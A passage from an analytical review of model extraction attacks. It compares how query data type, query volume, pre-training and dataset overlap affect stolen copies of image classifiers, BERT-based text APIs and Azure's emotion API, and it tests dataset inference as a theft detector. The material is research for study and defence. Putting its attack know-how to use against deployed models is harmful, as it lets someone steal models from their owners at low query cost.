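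This would also explain the asymmetry between CIFAR-10 and SVHN, since pictures of animals and vehicles are more varied than pictures of digits. But the evidence that complexity is a separate factor is weak. The study has one dataset harder than the original and one easier, and the easier one contains generated images instead of real photographs. Its high validation scores might only mean that the generated images resemble each other. The researchers note that some prompts kept producing nearly the same picture, and they limit their conclusion to data with the same context as the original. MNIST digits would be a poor choice against a CIFAR-10 classifier for reasons besides their simplicity.

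### When volume hides the effect

In experiments by Correia-Silva and colleagues, NPD data produced a better copy than PD data on the object task, which seems to contradict all this. The table gives each network's accuracy, averaged over the classes so that each class counts equally. The column "PD, true labels" shows models trained without the target, for comparison.

| Task | Target | PD, true labels | PD, target's labels | NPD, target's labels | NPD, then PD |
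|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 95.3% | 82.1% | 90.0% | 94.0% | 94.0% |
| Facial expressions | 88.7% | 82.5% | 83.4% | 83.0% | 87.4% |
| Crosswalks | 95.8% | 92.8% | 94.9% | 95.0% | 95.1% |
| Azure Emotion API | 35.1% | None | 35.4% | 34.1% | 34.8% |

The attacks in the PD and NPD columns used very different numbers of queries. Oliynyk and colleagues list 269,000 for the PD attack on the object classifier and 3.4 million for the NPD attack, almost 13 times as many. Many of the 269,000 were presumably altered copies of the same photographs, so the PD attack used even fewer different scenes. The 94.0% and 90.0% therefore show that a very large number of unrelated pictures can be better than a much smaller number of related ones, but not that unrelated pictures are better in general.

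The facial expression task had an even larger imbalance. Its PD set had 65,660 pictures and its NPD set about 52 times as many, yet the PD copy was slightly better. Querying the Azure service with the same two sets cost $6.57 for the PD pictures and $342.07 for the NPD pictures. An attacker who could find a small database of faces would save money and lose no accuracy. The Azure scores need some caution because the service was wrong on most of the test pictures, so a substitute with the same accuracy could still often disagree with it.

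In the object task, the comparison model scored 7.9 points lower than the PD copy, although both used the same pictures and the only intended difference was the labels. Correia-Silva and colleagues suggest that copying a target's predictions, mistakes included, may be more important than having correct labels for a small dataset. The gain from using the target's labels depends heavily on the task, and was only 0.9 points for facial expressions and 2.1 for crosswalks. Only part of a substitute's score comes from the target's answers, and the rest would be there without any attack.

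A large number of queries can also make up for the lack of real pictures. Truong and colleagues' attack trains a generator to make pictures on which the target and the substitute disagree, then trains the substitute on the target's answers. With 20 million queries, it reached 88.1% accuracy against their CIFAR-10 target. One of the label-only PD attacks by Oliynyk and colleagues, with a ResNet-18 substitute and the ResNet-34 trained from scratch as its target, reached 89.71% with 45,000 queries. Truong and colleagues' attack used more than 400 times as many queries and also received probabilities, so the similar accuracies don't show that the attackers' data was equally useful.

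### Text and pre-training

Text models show a similar trade-off between closeness and volume. In *Thieves on Sesame Street! Model Extraction of BERT-based APIs*, Krishna, Tomar and colleagues (2019) attacked models built on BERT, a language model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text. Without access to the target's training data, the attacker queried the target with either text based on Wikipedia or random sequences of words from Wikipedia's vocabulary.

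One target model classifies sentences as positive or negative with 93.1% accuracy. When the number of queries was a tenth of the size of the target's training set, a substitute trained with Wikipedia text reached 89.6% accuracy and one trained with random words reached 75.9%. When the number of queries equalled the size of the training set, the scores were 91.4% and 90.1%, so the gap shrank from almost 14 points to just over one. On a task with yes-or-no questions about a paragraph, however, the researchers could not get an attack with random words to work at all.

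They also attacked a model for SQuAD, a dataset in which the answer to each question is a piece of text from a given paragraph. They compared attacks that used original inputs, Wikipedia text and random words. The F1 scores below measure the overlap between the predicted and correct answers on a scale from 0 to 100. QANet is a question-answering network that did not start from a pre-trained language model. One version used GloVe, a ready-made list of numerical representations of words, and the other learned everything from the attacker's data.

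| Inputs | BERT substitute | QANet with GloVe | QANet without GloVe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SQuAD inputs | 90.6 | 79.5 | 70.3 |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 86.1 | 58.9 | 54.0 |
| Random words | 79.1 | 55.9 | 43.2 |

The 90.6 is the score of the target itself, which learned from the true answers, so it only approximates what a BERT substitute would score with original inputs. Moving from original inputs to Wikipedia text lowers the score by 4.5 points for BERT and by 20.6 for QANet with GloVe. A BERT substitute starts with much of the English it needs and uses the queries mainly to learn the task. QANet also has to learn the language, and the attacker's artificial questions are a poor source for that.

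The paragraphs in the Wikipedia inputs were close to the original data, because SQuAD's paragraphs also come from Wikipedia, but the questions were artificial. The researchers picked words from the paragraph at random, put a word such as "what" in front and added a question mark. When they left out the opening word and the question mark, the score with Wikipedia paragraphs fell from 86.1 to 81.7. Using SQuAD's own paragraphs with the artificial questions raised the share of exactly correct answers only slightly, from 77.1% to 78.1%. A single PD or NPD label for the whole attack would not show this difference between the paragraphs and the questions.

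Krishna and colleagues also ran a test that may explain why a substitute learns less from distant inputs. They trained five versions of the SQuAD target that differed only in the random numbers used during training. The five versions' answers had an average agreement of 96.9 F1 on SQuAD's training questions, but only 53.0 on the Wikipedia queries and 41.2 on random words. Many of a target's answers to unfamiliar inputs therefore depend on chance during its training, and a substitute that learns them learns little about the task. When the researchers kept only the queries on which the five versions agreed most, they got clearly better substitutes from the same number of queries.

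These models classify text or select a piece of it, so the figures may not carry over to chatbots that write long answers. The effect of pre-training probably matters for chatbots too, since an attacker today is unlikely to start from an untrained language model.

### Variation within a category

A useful category should allow at least a rough prediction of how well an attack will work. Data type was a poor predictor for three attacks in the comparison table by Oliynyk and colleagues, all of which targeted CIFAR-10 classifiers, used 8,000 queries and received only labels. Yan and colleagues reached a fidelity of 59.90% with original data and 32.20% with NPD. SwiftTheft also used NPD but reached 71.45%, more than 11 points above the original-data attack, which someone who knew only the categories would have expected to do best.

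The two results from Yan and colleagues are in the expected order, almost 28 points apart. This fits the controlled experiments, where closer data usually did better when the rest of the attack stayed the same. Across papers, results with NPD data span 39 points, which is more than the difference between original and NPD data in the one paper that tested both at this budget.

Query selection is one possible explanation. SwiftTheft used active learning, which chooses the pictures that seem most informative for the substitute, and the table lists no such method for Yan and colleagues. But when Oliynyk and colleagues added active learning to their attacks with generated images, the effect on fidelity ranged from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 5. The effect could be larger for NPD data, because a random sample of unrelated pictures may contain many that the target puts into the same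 few classes, but it would have to be far larger to explain a difference of 39 points.

The substitute's pre-training and architecture could affect fidelity more than the type of data. When the target was a ResNet-34 trained from scratch, a SimpleNet substitute also trained from scratch reached only 51.01% fidelity with 1,000 original images. A pre-trained ResNet-18 reached 66.32% with 1,000 generated images, so changing the substitute was enough to put generated images ahead of original ones. This comparison can't separate the effects of architecture and pre-training because the two substitutes differ in both. However, the pre-trained ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 substitutes were within about four points of each other at this budget on all three datasets, which suggests that pre-training accounted for much of the difference. A substitute pre-trained on ImageNet has already learned from many labelled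 photographs of animals and vehicles.

SwiftTheft used the same architecture for the substitute as for the target, while Yan and colleagues tested both matching and different architectures. Matching the target's architecture seems to matter less than choosing a suitable one. With 1,000 original images, a ResNet-18 substitute copied the ResNet-34 target better than a ResNet-34 substitute did. Oliynyk and colleagues recommend choosing the architecture to suit the amount and complexity of the attacker's data.

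The NPD pictures may also have been very different. House numbers and handwritten digits would both be NPD data for a CIFAR-10 target. In the experiments by Truong and colleagues, house numbers produced a substitute with 66.6% accuracy, while handwritten digits produced one with 37.2%, with the same target and the same maximum number of pictures. Any of these factors, or a combination of them, could explain the difference between SwiftTheft and the attack by Yan and colleagues.

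Both attacks received only labels, so the form of the target's answers can't explain that difference. It does matter elsewhere in the table. With NPD data and 100,000 queries, the attack in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* reaches 88.20% accuracy when the target returns probabilities and 53.60% when it returns labels. It can be hard to establish which form an attack received. The table lists the attack by Correia-Silva and colleagues as receiving probabilities, but their paper describes a target that returns class labels.

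Generated data's position in the ranking is no more reliable. Oliynyk and colleagues' attack with 5,000 generated images and query selection reached 74.20% fidelity, higher than either 8,000-query NPD attack, although they describe the attacker who has only generated images as having the weakest knowledge. The generated images showed the target's ten classes and the substitute was pre-trained, so this attacker had advantages that the term "data-free" doesn't suggest. The result fits better with Oliynyk and colleagues' 2023 survey, which left artificial data unranked.

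## When target and substitute are trained on parts of one dataset

Suppose someone shuffles the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, trains the target on half of them and gives the attacker the other half. Whether the attacker's images in this half-split count as original data depends on the definition.

Under the distribution definition, the held-out half of the dataset is original data, because it comes from the same distribution as the target's training data. Under the training-set definition, it is problem-domain data, because the target did not train on it. Oliynyk and colleagues chose the distribution definition in their 2025 review because the held-out half is much closer to the training data than other problem-domain data is.

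This argument is reasonable. The usual PD data for a CIFAR-10 classifier would be something like CINIC-10, which lowered the attacker's fidelity by 4 to 11 points in the experiments described earlier. The held-out half of CIFAR-10 doesn't have this disadvantage, because the images were split at random. The distribution definition is also easier to apply, since a reader who knows that the target and substitute were both trained on CIFAR-10 can classify the attack without a list of files.

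The best argument for the training-set definition is that the target was trained on only one half of the images, so its answers to the two halves may differ. An attacker also gets the two kinds of data in different ways. Training images come from a leak or from a public dataset that the owner used, while new images from the same distribution require access to the same source, such as the same hospital's scanner.

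The attack by Papernot and colleagues, which starts from a few handwritten digits, shows how the two definitions differ. An attacker who needs 100 digits could take them from the MNIST test set or write them by hand. If the target was trained on the MNIST training set, both are PD data under the training-set definition, because neither was used in training. Under the distribution definition, the test images are original data and the attacker's own digits are PD data. This may be why the 2023 survey and the 2025 review classify the attack differently.

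### What the target's answers reveal

Here, an image is "seen" if the target trained on it and "unseen" if it didn't. Large networks can fit their training images almost perfectly. *ML-Doctor* (Liu, Wen and colleagues, 2021), a study of four kinds of attack on image classifiers, trained 20 targets on four datasets. All 20 had a training accuracy of 100%, but their test accuracies ranged from 51.7% to 91.6%.

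If such a target returns only labels, the attacker can't learn about its mistakes from images in its training set, because the target returns the labels those images already had. The attacker doesn't have to label the images, but training the substitute is then the same as training an ordinary classifier on the original dataset.

For 25,000 unseen images, however, a target with a test accuracy of 93.61% would return about 1,600 wrong labels, since $25{,}000 \times 0.0639 \approx 1{,}598$. The attacker therefore receives some of the target's own mistakes, but can't tell which labels are wrong.

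To see what this does to the two scores, let $e$ be the target's error rate on the test images. Among the test images that the target gets wrong, let $r$ be the share on which the substitute repeats the mistake and $c$ the share on which it gives the correct answer. (On the rest, it makes a different mistake.) If $J$ is the share of test images that both models get right, then

$$\text{Fidelity} = J + e\,r, \qquad \text{Accuracy} = J + e\,c$$

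and so

$$\text{Fidelity} - \text{Accuracy} = e\,(r - c).$$

Seen images give the substitute almost no wrong labels, which should keep $r$ low and $c$ high. Its accuracy should then be higher than its fidelity. Unseen images should raise $r$ and lower $c$, increasing fidelity and reducing accuracy. The size of the effect depends on whether the substitute learns a pattern from the wrong labels. A large network might memorise them instead, and then it wouldn't make the same mistakes on new images.

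If the target returns probabilities, it can reveal something about itself even when its label is correct. For an unseen photograph of a cat, it might return 0.70 for cat, 0.25 for dog and 0.05 spread over the other eight classes. For a seen one, it might return 0.99 for cat and spread the remaining 0.01 over the other nine. A standard measure of how spread out these probabilities are is the entropy,

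$$H = -\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability of class $k$. It is about 1.23 bits for the first answer and 0.11 for the second. The second answer tells the attacker little more than the label "cat" would, at least if the substitute's training pays little attention to very small probabilities.

The argument so far rests on reasoning alone. A direct test would query one target with equal numbers of seen and unseen images. None of the studies below does exactly that, but three provide evidence.

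### A substitute more accurate than its target

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues' best copy of the ResNet-34 trained from scratch was more accurate than the target, at 96.67% compared with 93.61%. This substitute was a pre-trained ResNet-34 that learned from 45,000 CIFAR-10 images. As with the ResNet-18 substitute described earlier, one possible explanation is that the target's labels were almost all correct, and another is that the substitute was pre-trained.

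Whether the labels were correct depends on which images the target had trained on. The researchers don't state this in the text, but they report a "query score", the number of queries per image in the target's training set, which they calculate by dividing by 50,000. This implies that the target trained on the whole CIFAR-10 training set and so had already seen every image the attacker sent.

The scores also support this. The table shows the accuracy of pre-trained ResNet-34 substitutes after 45,000 queries to each of the three targets.

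| Target | Target's accuracy | Substitute, CIFAR-10 queries | Substitute, CINIC-10 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleNet | 91.76% | 96.29% | 88.73% |
| ResNet-34, from scratch | 93.61% | 96.67% | 90.15% |
| ResNet-34, pre-trained | 97.14% | 96.49% | 93.28% |

With CINIC-10 queries, a more accurate target gives a more accurate substitute, and the three substitutes' accuracies span 4.6 points. With CIFAR-10 queries, they are within 0.4 points of each other, so the choice of target made almost no difference. This is expected if all three targets returned the true label for nearly every image. If the targets had not been trained on these images, SimpleNet would have returned about 3,700 wrong labels and the pre-trained ResNet-34 about 1,300, which should have produced a larger difference between the substitutes.

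Pre-training mattered too. A SimpleNet substitute trained from scratch on the same 45,000 images, with labels from the same ResNet-34, reached only 90.45%. Both substitutes did slightly worse than the same kinds of network trained as targets, presumably on 50,000 true labels. The ResNet-34's labels were close to the true ones, which probably explains why its mistakes didn't limit the better substitute. That substitute reached 96.67% because of its pre-training and architecture.

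The mistakes fit the prediction for this target. With CIFAR-10 queries, the pre-trained ResNet-34 substitute corrected 71% of the target's mistakes and repeated 21%. With CINIC-10 queries, it corrected 41% and repeated 42%. But CINIC-10 also differs from CIFAR-10 in its distribution, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of using seen rather than unseen images.

The pre-trained target is an exception. Its ResNet-34 substitute repeated 51% of the target's mistakes with CIFAR-10 queries and 42% with CINIC-10 queries. Oliynyk and colleagues speculate that a substitute copies mistakes better when it was trained in the same way as the target. Here both models were pre-trained on ImageNet, so they may have shared some mistakes from the start. Repeated mistakes therefore don't prove that the attacker's labels contained mistakes.

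### The same target, seen and unseen queries

Liu and colleagues come closest to the direct test. They randomly divided each dataset into four equal parts and trained the target on the first. The attacker queried the target with either a random 70% of that part, which they call a "partial" training dataset, or all of another part, a "shadow" dataset. Both sets come from the same distribution, but the target was not trained on the shadow set. The target returned probabilities, and the substitute had the same architecture as the target. They used a third part as the test set.

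The table gives the fidelity for a small network called SimpleCNN, averaged over ten runs. UTKFace and CelebA contain photographs of faces, and Fashion-MNIST contains greyscale pictures of clothing. The last two columns are for targets trained with DP-SGD, a method that adds noise during training to limit each image's influence on the model.

| Dataset | Target's accuracy | Unseen | Seen | Unseen, DP-SGD | Seen, DP-SGD |
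|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.3% | 93.2% | 90.6% | 92.8% | 92.7% |
| UTKFace | 81.8% | 90.7% | 85.1% | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| CelebA | 70.7% | 80.3% | 75.4% | 90.3% | 90.3% |
| STL-10 | 51.7% | 66.3% | 52.5% | 50.1% | 47.7% |

For the ordinary targets, unseen images produced a better copy than seen images on all four datasets. The advantage ranged from 2.6 points on Fashion-MNIST to 13.8 points on STL-10. The target's own accuracy also differed most on STL-10, where it classified every seen image correctly but only about half of the unseen ones. In a separate experiment with the larger VGG19 architecture, the advantage of unseen images was 3 points on Fashion-MNIST, 10 on UTKFace and 11 on STL-10.

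Liu and colleagues suggest that the target is more confident about its training images and that its probabilities for them therefore contain less information. But the attacker with seen images also had 30% fewer images. On Fashion-MNIST, for instance, this attacker could send 12,250 images, while the other attacker could send 17,500. More queries usually produce a better copy, so some of the other attacker's advantage could come from its extra queries.

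The DP-SGD results suggest that the number of images isn't the main reason for the difference in fidelity. The attacker with seen images still had 30% fewer images, but the difference almost disappeared on three datasets and fell to 2.4 points on STL-10. DP-SGD makes a model respond more similarly to seen and unseen images. In the same experiments, an attacker who tried to guess from the target's answers whether it had trained on a given image did no better than chance. This evidence isn't conclusive, because DP-SGD also made the targets less accurate, and a copy of a less accurate target may depend less on the number of queries.

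In this experiment, the attacker with part of the training set made the worse copies, although Liu and colleagues had ranked that attacker as the stronger of the two. Oliynyk and colleagues ranked original data the same way in their 2023 survey. The results also raise doubts about an explanation in *ML-Doctor*. Liu and colleagues found that models which overfit their training data are harder to steal, and suggested that this is because the attacker usually can't get the exact images the model has memorised. If so, the attacker with 70% of those images should have done well, but did worse than the other attacker.

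This is good evidence that the training-set definition captures a real difference, though its supporters may have expected the opposite difference. But it doesn't show that unseen CIFAR-10 images belong in the same category as CINIC-10. Researchers could keep the distribution definition and also report whether the target trained on the attacker's images. At present this information is easily lost. For example, the summary table in *Attackers Can Do Better* covers both kinds of query with a single entry for *ML-Doctor*, under original data.

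### Results from an actual half-split

In *On the Limitations of Model Stealing with Uncertainty Quantification Models*, Pape, Däubener and colleagues (2023) split the training images of CIFAR-10 in half, and did the same with SVHN, a dataset of house numbers. For each dataset, they trained the target on one half and queried it with the other. The target returned only labels. The researchers wanted to know whether an attacker who is unsure of the target's architecture can make a better copy by combining the predictions of several models.

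The attacks covered three targets of different sizes. The small and medium targets were trained from scratch, while the large one was a pre-trained ResNet152. The table compares a single pre-trained ResNet152 substitute with a combination of six different pre-trained networks.

| Dataset and target | Target's accuracy | Fidelity, one network | Fidelity, six networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small | 83.6% | 85.18% | 86.96% |
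| CIFAR-10, medium | 88.2% | 88.91% | 90.49% |
| CIFAR-10, large | 93.7% | 93.72% | 94.09% |
| SVHN, small | 88.5% | 91.06% | 92.55% |
| SVHN, medium | 92.0% | 92.93% | 94.08% |
| SVHN, large | 95.6% | 95.74% | 95.84% |

Combining networks helped a little, and all twelve fidelity scores are higher than the target's accuracy. A substitute that labelled every test image correctly would agree with the target exactly as often as the target is right, so its fidelity would equal the target's accuracy. To score higher, a substitute has to repeat some of the target's mistakes. Since $J$ can't be greater than $1-e$, the share that it repeats is at least

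$$r \geq \frac{\text{Fidelity} - (1-e)}{e}.$$

This gives at least 35% for the small SVHN target and the six combined networks, and at least 20% for the small CIFAR-10 target. The true shares are probably higher, because the substitutes must have misclassified some images that the target got right.

In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues conclude that a target's accuracy limits the fidelity of its copies. In support, they cite results from Pape and colleagues, where fidelity rises with the target's accuracy but also exceeds it by as much as 4 points. In Oliynyk and colleagues' own experiments, where the target had probably seen the queries, the best fidelity scores were within about 0.3 points of the target's accuracy. This difference would be expected if images the target hasn't seen teach a substitute more of the target's mistakes.

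Other explanations are possible. Pape and colleagues' small targets made more mistakes, and some of those mistakes may have been easy to predict. Pape and colleagues also measured the target's accuracy and the substitute's fidelity on different halves of the test set. On CIFAR-10, each half has 5,000 images, so a score near 94% has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points. The differences for the large targets are mostly too small to distinguish from chance. The paper doesn't report the substitutes' accuracy, so the shares $r$ and $c$ can't be calculated exactly.

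### Three complications

Splitting a dataset in half also changes the target, because a model trained on half the data is usually weaker. In *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference*, Szyller, Zhang and colleagues (2022) trained networks on a random 25,000 images from CIFAR-10, and these averaged 87% accuracy. Elsewhere in the study, networks apparently trained on all 50,000 images reached 92%. The corresponding figures for CIFAR-100 were 65% and 73%.

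A less accurate target returns more wrong labels. For 25,000 unseen images, a target with 87% accuracy returns about 3,250 wrong labels, compared with 2,000 at 92%. If one paper trains its target on all of CIFAR-10 and queries it with the same images, and another trains on half and queries with the other half, their results can differ because of the queries or because of the target. Pre-training can reduce the accuracy lost by halving the training set, as with the large target of Pape and colleagues, which reached 93.7% with half the training images. But pre-training is then another difference between the two papers.

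Within a single paper, a half-split could avoid this problem. The researcher could train the target on one half, query it with each half in turn and compare the two substitutes. Both attacks would then have the same target and the same number of queries. Liu and colleagues used nearly this design, but with a 30% difference in numbers.

A researcher could also train the target on the whole training set and take the queries from the test set. The target then loses no training data, and none of the queries were used to train it. But a standard dataset such as CIFAR-10 has only 10,000 test images. If the attacker uses 5,000 of them, only 5,000 remain for measuring fidelity, and the score is no longer based on the same test images as other papers' scores. If the researcher measures fidelity on all 10,000 anyway, the score will be too high, because the substitute was trained on the target's outputs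 for half of them. Taking 100 digits from the MNIST test set to start an attack is much less of a problem, since 9,900 are left.

Near-duplicate images, such as two crops of one photograph or two frames from one video, cause a different problem. A random split can put one in the target's half and the other in the attacker's. The attacker's image then counts as unseen in the file list, but the target has trained on an almost identical image and will probably respond to it as it would to a training image.

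If an image has one near-duplicate, the chance that a half-split separates them is about one in two. With $k$ near-duplicates, the chance that at least one ends up in the other half is roughly

$$1 - \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^k.$$

Suppose a driver photographing German traffic signs takes three pictures of each sign while approaching it. If the pictures are split randomly in half between the target and the attacker, about three quarters of the attacker's pictures would show a sign that also appears in the target's training data. Splitting by sign would avoid this, but the attacker's data would then be less similar to the target's.

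Near-duplicates are especially awkward for the training-set definition, because a crop or a slightly brighter copy of an image is a different file. Under the distribution definition, they don't change the category, but they can still change the result. A reader who knows only that the researcher split the dataset in half can't tell how many near-duplicates there were.

### Testing who trained on what

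The difference between the two definitions also matters after an attack, when an owner suspects that someone else's model is a copy. *Dataset Inference* (Maini, Yaghini and Papernot, 2021) proposes a test that relies on the owner's private training images. The test assumes that every copy of a model contains some information from that model's training set, however the attacker made the copy. A copy should therefore be more certain about the owner's training images than about other images from the same distribution.

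They measure certainty by the prediction margin, which is how far an input is from the point where the model would change its answer. A simplified case shows why training increases it. Each example has a label $y$ of $+1$ or $-1$, some features that depend on the label, and $D$ features $x_2$ of pure noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A linear classifier goes through the $m$ training examples once. Its weights for the noise features become

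$$w_2 = \sum_{i=1}^{m} y^{(i)} x_2^{(i)}.$$

The noise features then add $y\,(w_2 \cdot x_2)$ to an example's margin. If the example was in the training set, the sum $w_2$ includes its noise, and the dot product of that noise with itself is $D\sigma^2$ on average. If the example is new, its noise is not in the sum, and the added term is zero on average. Training examples therefore have margins that are larger by $D\sigma^2$ on average. Random variation can hide this difference in a single example, but the owner can average over many.

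For a real network, the owner can estimate the margin by adding more and more noise to an image until the suspect model changes its answer. A small regression model, trained on the owner's network, turns these measurements into a score for how likely the image is to have been private training data. A statistical test then compares the suspect's scores on private images with its scores on public ones. Maini and colleagues report detecting stolen models with more than 99% confidence after revealing as few as 50 private images.

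This test should not flag a competitor who collected similar images independently. Szyller and colleagues checked for such false positives by splitting CIFAR-10 in half. The owner trained a model on one half, and an independent party trained another on the other half with the true labels, so neither model was a copy. The public images were the CIFAR-10 test set. The table gives averages over five runs, each with 10 private images. The p-value is roughly the probability of such a large difference by chance if the model's certainty were no higher on private images than on public ones.

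| Model | Trained on | Accuracy | Difference in score | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner's | First half | 87% | 1.62 | $10^{-18}$ |
| Independent | Second half | 87% | 1.14 | $10^{-8}$ |
| Earlier control | CIFAR-10 test set | 64% | −0.29 | 0.46 |

The test wrongly classified the independent model as stolen, and the accusation became stronger when the owner revealed more private images. On CIFAR-100, the independent model's difference was only 0.32, compared with 1.80 for the owner's model, but the test still flagged it as stolen.

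The third row shows why the original evaluation could have missed the problem. The independent model in that evaluation was trained on the same public images used for comparison, which would tend to make it more confident on those images than on the private ones. A real competitor would be unlikely to train on exactly the images the owner picks as the public set.

The false accusation is still surprising, because the independent model had trained on neither the owner's half nor the test images. If both sets came from the same distribution, the model should have been equally certain about them, on average. Szyller and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, two models trained on the same distribution have similar margins for the same input. This helps explain why the test can't separate the two models, but not why the independent model was more certain about the owner's images. Near-duplicates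 across the two halves could contribute, but they would have to be very common to affect most of a random sample of 10 images. The CIFAR-10 training and test sets may also differ slightly in a way that the regression model detects. Szyller and colleagues trained the regression model on more data and made it larger, but neither change removed the false accusations.

For a half-split attack, this means the test can't show whether anyone queried the target. A thief would train on the second half with the target's labels, and an honest competitor on the same half with the true labels. If the target is 87% accurate, the two training sets would differ in only about 3,250 of their 25,000 labels. The competitor's images are original data under the distribution definition but not under the training-set definition, and dataset inference is useful as proof of theft only if it can tell those two cases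 apart.

Szyller and colleagues describe how this could happen. Two companies might buy data from a vendor that generates a separate set for each client from one distribution, or they might work in such a narrow field that their data is very similar. The test can also miss real theft. When a simulated thief took the owner's training images and trained a model on them to resist small changes to its inputs, the test no longer flagged the model, although the model's accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 92% to 86%.

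## When the attacker's dataset shares classes or images with the target's

In a half-split, the attacker's data and the target's come from one dataset. Most attackers use a different dataset, but it often shares classes or images with the target's. For example, someone who queries a CIFAR-10 classifier with ImageNet pictures sends it many photographs of dogs, and "dog" is a CIFAR-10 class. A dataset compiled from older ones may contain the same images the target was trained on.

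### Class overlap and sample overlap

Two datasets have class overlap if some of the same categories occur in both, and sample overlap if some of the same images do. Let $C_T$ and $C_A$ be the classes in the target's and the attacker's data, and let $S_T$ and $Q$ again be the target's training images and the attacker's queries. Three ratios then describe the overlap:

$$o_{\text{class}} = \frac{|C_A \cap C_T|}{|C_T|}, \qquad o_{\text{query}} = \frac{|Q \cap S_T|}{|Q|}, \qquad o_{\text{train}} = \frac{|Q \cap S_T|}{|S_T|}$$

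$o_{\text{class}}$ is the share of the target's classes that the attacker's data covers, $o_{\text{query}}$ is the share of the attacker's images that are also in the target's training set, and $o_{\text{train}}$ is the share of the target's training images that the attacker has. The two image ratios have the same numerator, the number of shared images, but different denominators, so they are equal only when both sets have the same size.

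The table gives the ratios for four attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers. The target trained on 25,000 images in the half-split row and on all 50,000 in the other rows.

| Attacker's images | $o_{\text{class}}$ | $o_{\text{query}}$ | $o_{\text{train}}$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 of the target's training images, all of cats | 10% | 100% | 2% |
| All 270,000 images of CINIC-10 | 100% | 19% | 100% |
| The held-out half of a half-split | 100% | 0% | 0% |
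| Photographs of furniture | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cat photographs are all original data, but the attacker has no examples of the other nine classes. An attacker with all of CINIC-10 has every image that trained the target, though more than 80% of the attacker's images are not among them. Both image ratios are zero for the held-out half and for the furniture, even though the two sets are at opposite extremes as queries. Readers learn very little from "20% overlap" unless the paper specifies which ratio it means.

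### What CINIC-10 contains

The second row of the table is possible because of how Darlow, Antoniou and colleagues (2018) built their dataset in *CINIC-10 Is Not ImageNet or CIFAR-10*. They wanted a larger and harder alternative to CIFAR-10, so they took all 60,000 CIFAR-10 images and added 210,000 ImageNet images, shrunk to the same size. They divided these into training, validation and test splits of 90,000 images, each with 20,000 from CIFAR-10 and 70,000 from ImageNet. CINIC-10's test split contains the whole CIFAR-10 test set. The file names record where each image came from, so anyone can remove the CIFAR-10 images.

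In *Attackers Can Do Better*, Oliynyk and colleagues don't say which split their CINIC-10 images came from or whether they removed the CIFAR-10 images. Their largest query budget was 45,000 images. If they drew these at random without removing any, about 10,000 would be from CIFAR-10, because CIFAR-10 images make up two ninths of every CINIC-10 split. The number from the CIFAR-10 test set would depend on the split.

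| Source of the 45,000 images | CIFAR-10 training images | CIFAR-10 test images |
|---|---|---|
| CINIC-10's training or validation split | 10,000 | 0 |
| All three splits together | 8,333 | 1,667 |
| CINIC-10's test split | 5,000 | 5,000 |

In the first row, the attacker's "problem-domain" data would include a fifth of the images that trained the target, and these are original data under either definition. The other rows have an additional problem. Oliynyk and colleagues measured fidelity on the CIFAR-10 test set, so the substitute would have trained on the target's answers to some of the test images. Suppose these are a share $s$ of the test set and the substitute has memorised all of those answers. If its fidelity on the remaining test images is $F$, the reported score is

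$$F_{\text{reported}} = s + (1-s)\,F.$$

For a reported fidelity of 89.64%, one of the scores at 45,000 queries, the true value could then be as low as 87.6% if the images came from all three splits, or 79.3% if they came only from the test split. These are worst cases, since a substitute is unlikely to memorise every answer, and they don't arise if the researchers used the training or validation split.

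It is unclear from the published scores whether the CINIC-10 sample included images from CIFAR-10. In these experiments, 5,000 CINIC-10 images were about as useful as 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, and an unfiltered sample of 5,000 would contain about 1,100 images from CIFAR-10. Those images may account for most of the sample's usefulness. But the match could also be a coincidence, if an ImageNet picture of a cat is less useful to this attacker than a CIFAR-10 one. Repeating the attack with only the ImageNet images would answer the question.

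Two datasets can share class names without showing the same things. CINIC-10 has the same classes as CIFAR-10 but combines images from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Darlow and colleagues chose ImageNet categories to match each CIFAR-10 class, and they note that "deer" ended up with some cows and goats. The ImageNet pictures are also less neatly cropped and centred.

### How much of ImageNet is unrelated

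Comparing class names can also understate the overlap. *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* reproduced the Knockoff Nets attack on three of its original datasets and added two more, CIFAR-10 and GTSRB (German traffic signs in 43 classes). It queried each target with 100,000 ImageNet images, 100 from every class, and reported how many of the target's labels also occur in ImageNet. The last column below is the substitute's accuracy divided by the target's.

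| Target's dataset | Labels also in ImageNet | Target's accuracy | Substitute's accuracy | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech256 (objects) | 42% | 74.6% | 72.2% | 97% |
| CUBS200 (birds) | 1% | 77.2% | 70.9% | 92% |
| Diabetic5 (retinas) | None | 71.1% | 53.5% | 75% |
| GTSRB (traffic signs) | None | 98.1% | 94.8% | 97% |
| CIFAR-10 | None | 94.6% | 88.2% | 93% |

For Caltech256, 42% is about 108 classes. If each corresponds to one ImageNet class, about 10,800 of the queries showed something the target had learned to recognise. That is a large number for an attack with supposedly unrelated data, since the target itself trained on only 23,703 images. For CUBS200, 1% is two species, or about 200 queries.

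Class overlap does not predict the last column well. The traffic sign classifier has no labels in common with ImageNet, but its copy recovered as much of the target's accuracy as the copy of the Caltech256 classifier did. The tasks differ too much in difficulty for this comparison to isolate the effect of overlap. For example, traffic signs have a few bold colours and shapes, whereas the marks of disease in a retina can be tiny.

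The "none" for CIFAR-10 is true only of the class names. CIFAR-10 has one class called "dog", while ImageNet has more than 100 classes for individual breeds. At 100 images per class, the attacker sent over 10,000 photographs of dogs, about twice as many as there are in the CIFAR-10 training set. Darlow and colleagues found at least 21,939 matching ImageNet pictures for every CIFAR-10 class, but they searched a larger release than the usual 1,000-class version, which may have far fewer matches for some classes. Even so, a researcher comparing the same two collections can find an overlap of 0% by name or close to 100% by content.

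The figure for CUBS200 has a similar weakness, because ImageNet contains many birds outside the 200 species. The substitute model can't learn what a particular species of warbler looks like from photographs of these other birds, but it can probably learn more about beaks and plumage from them than from photographs of lorries.

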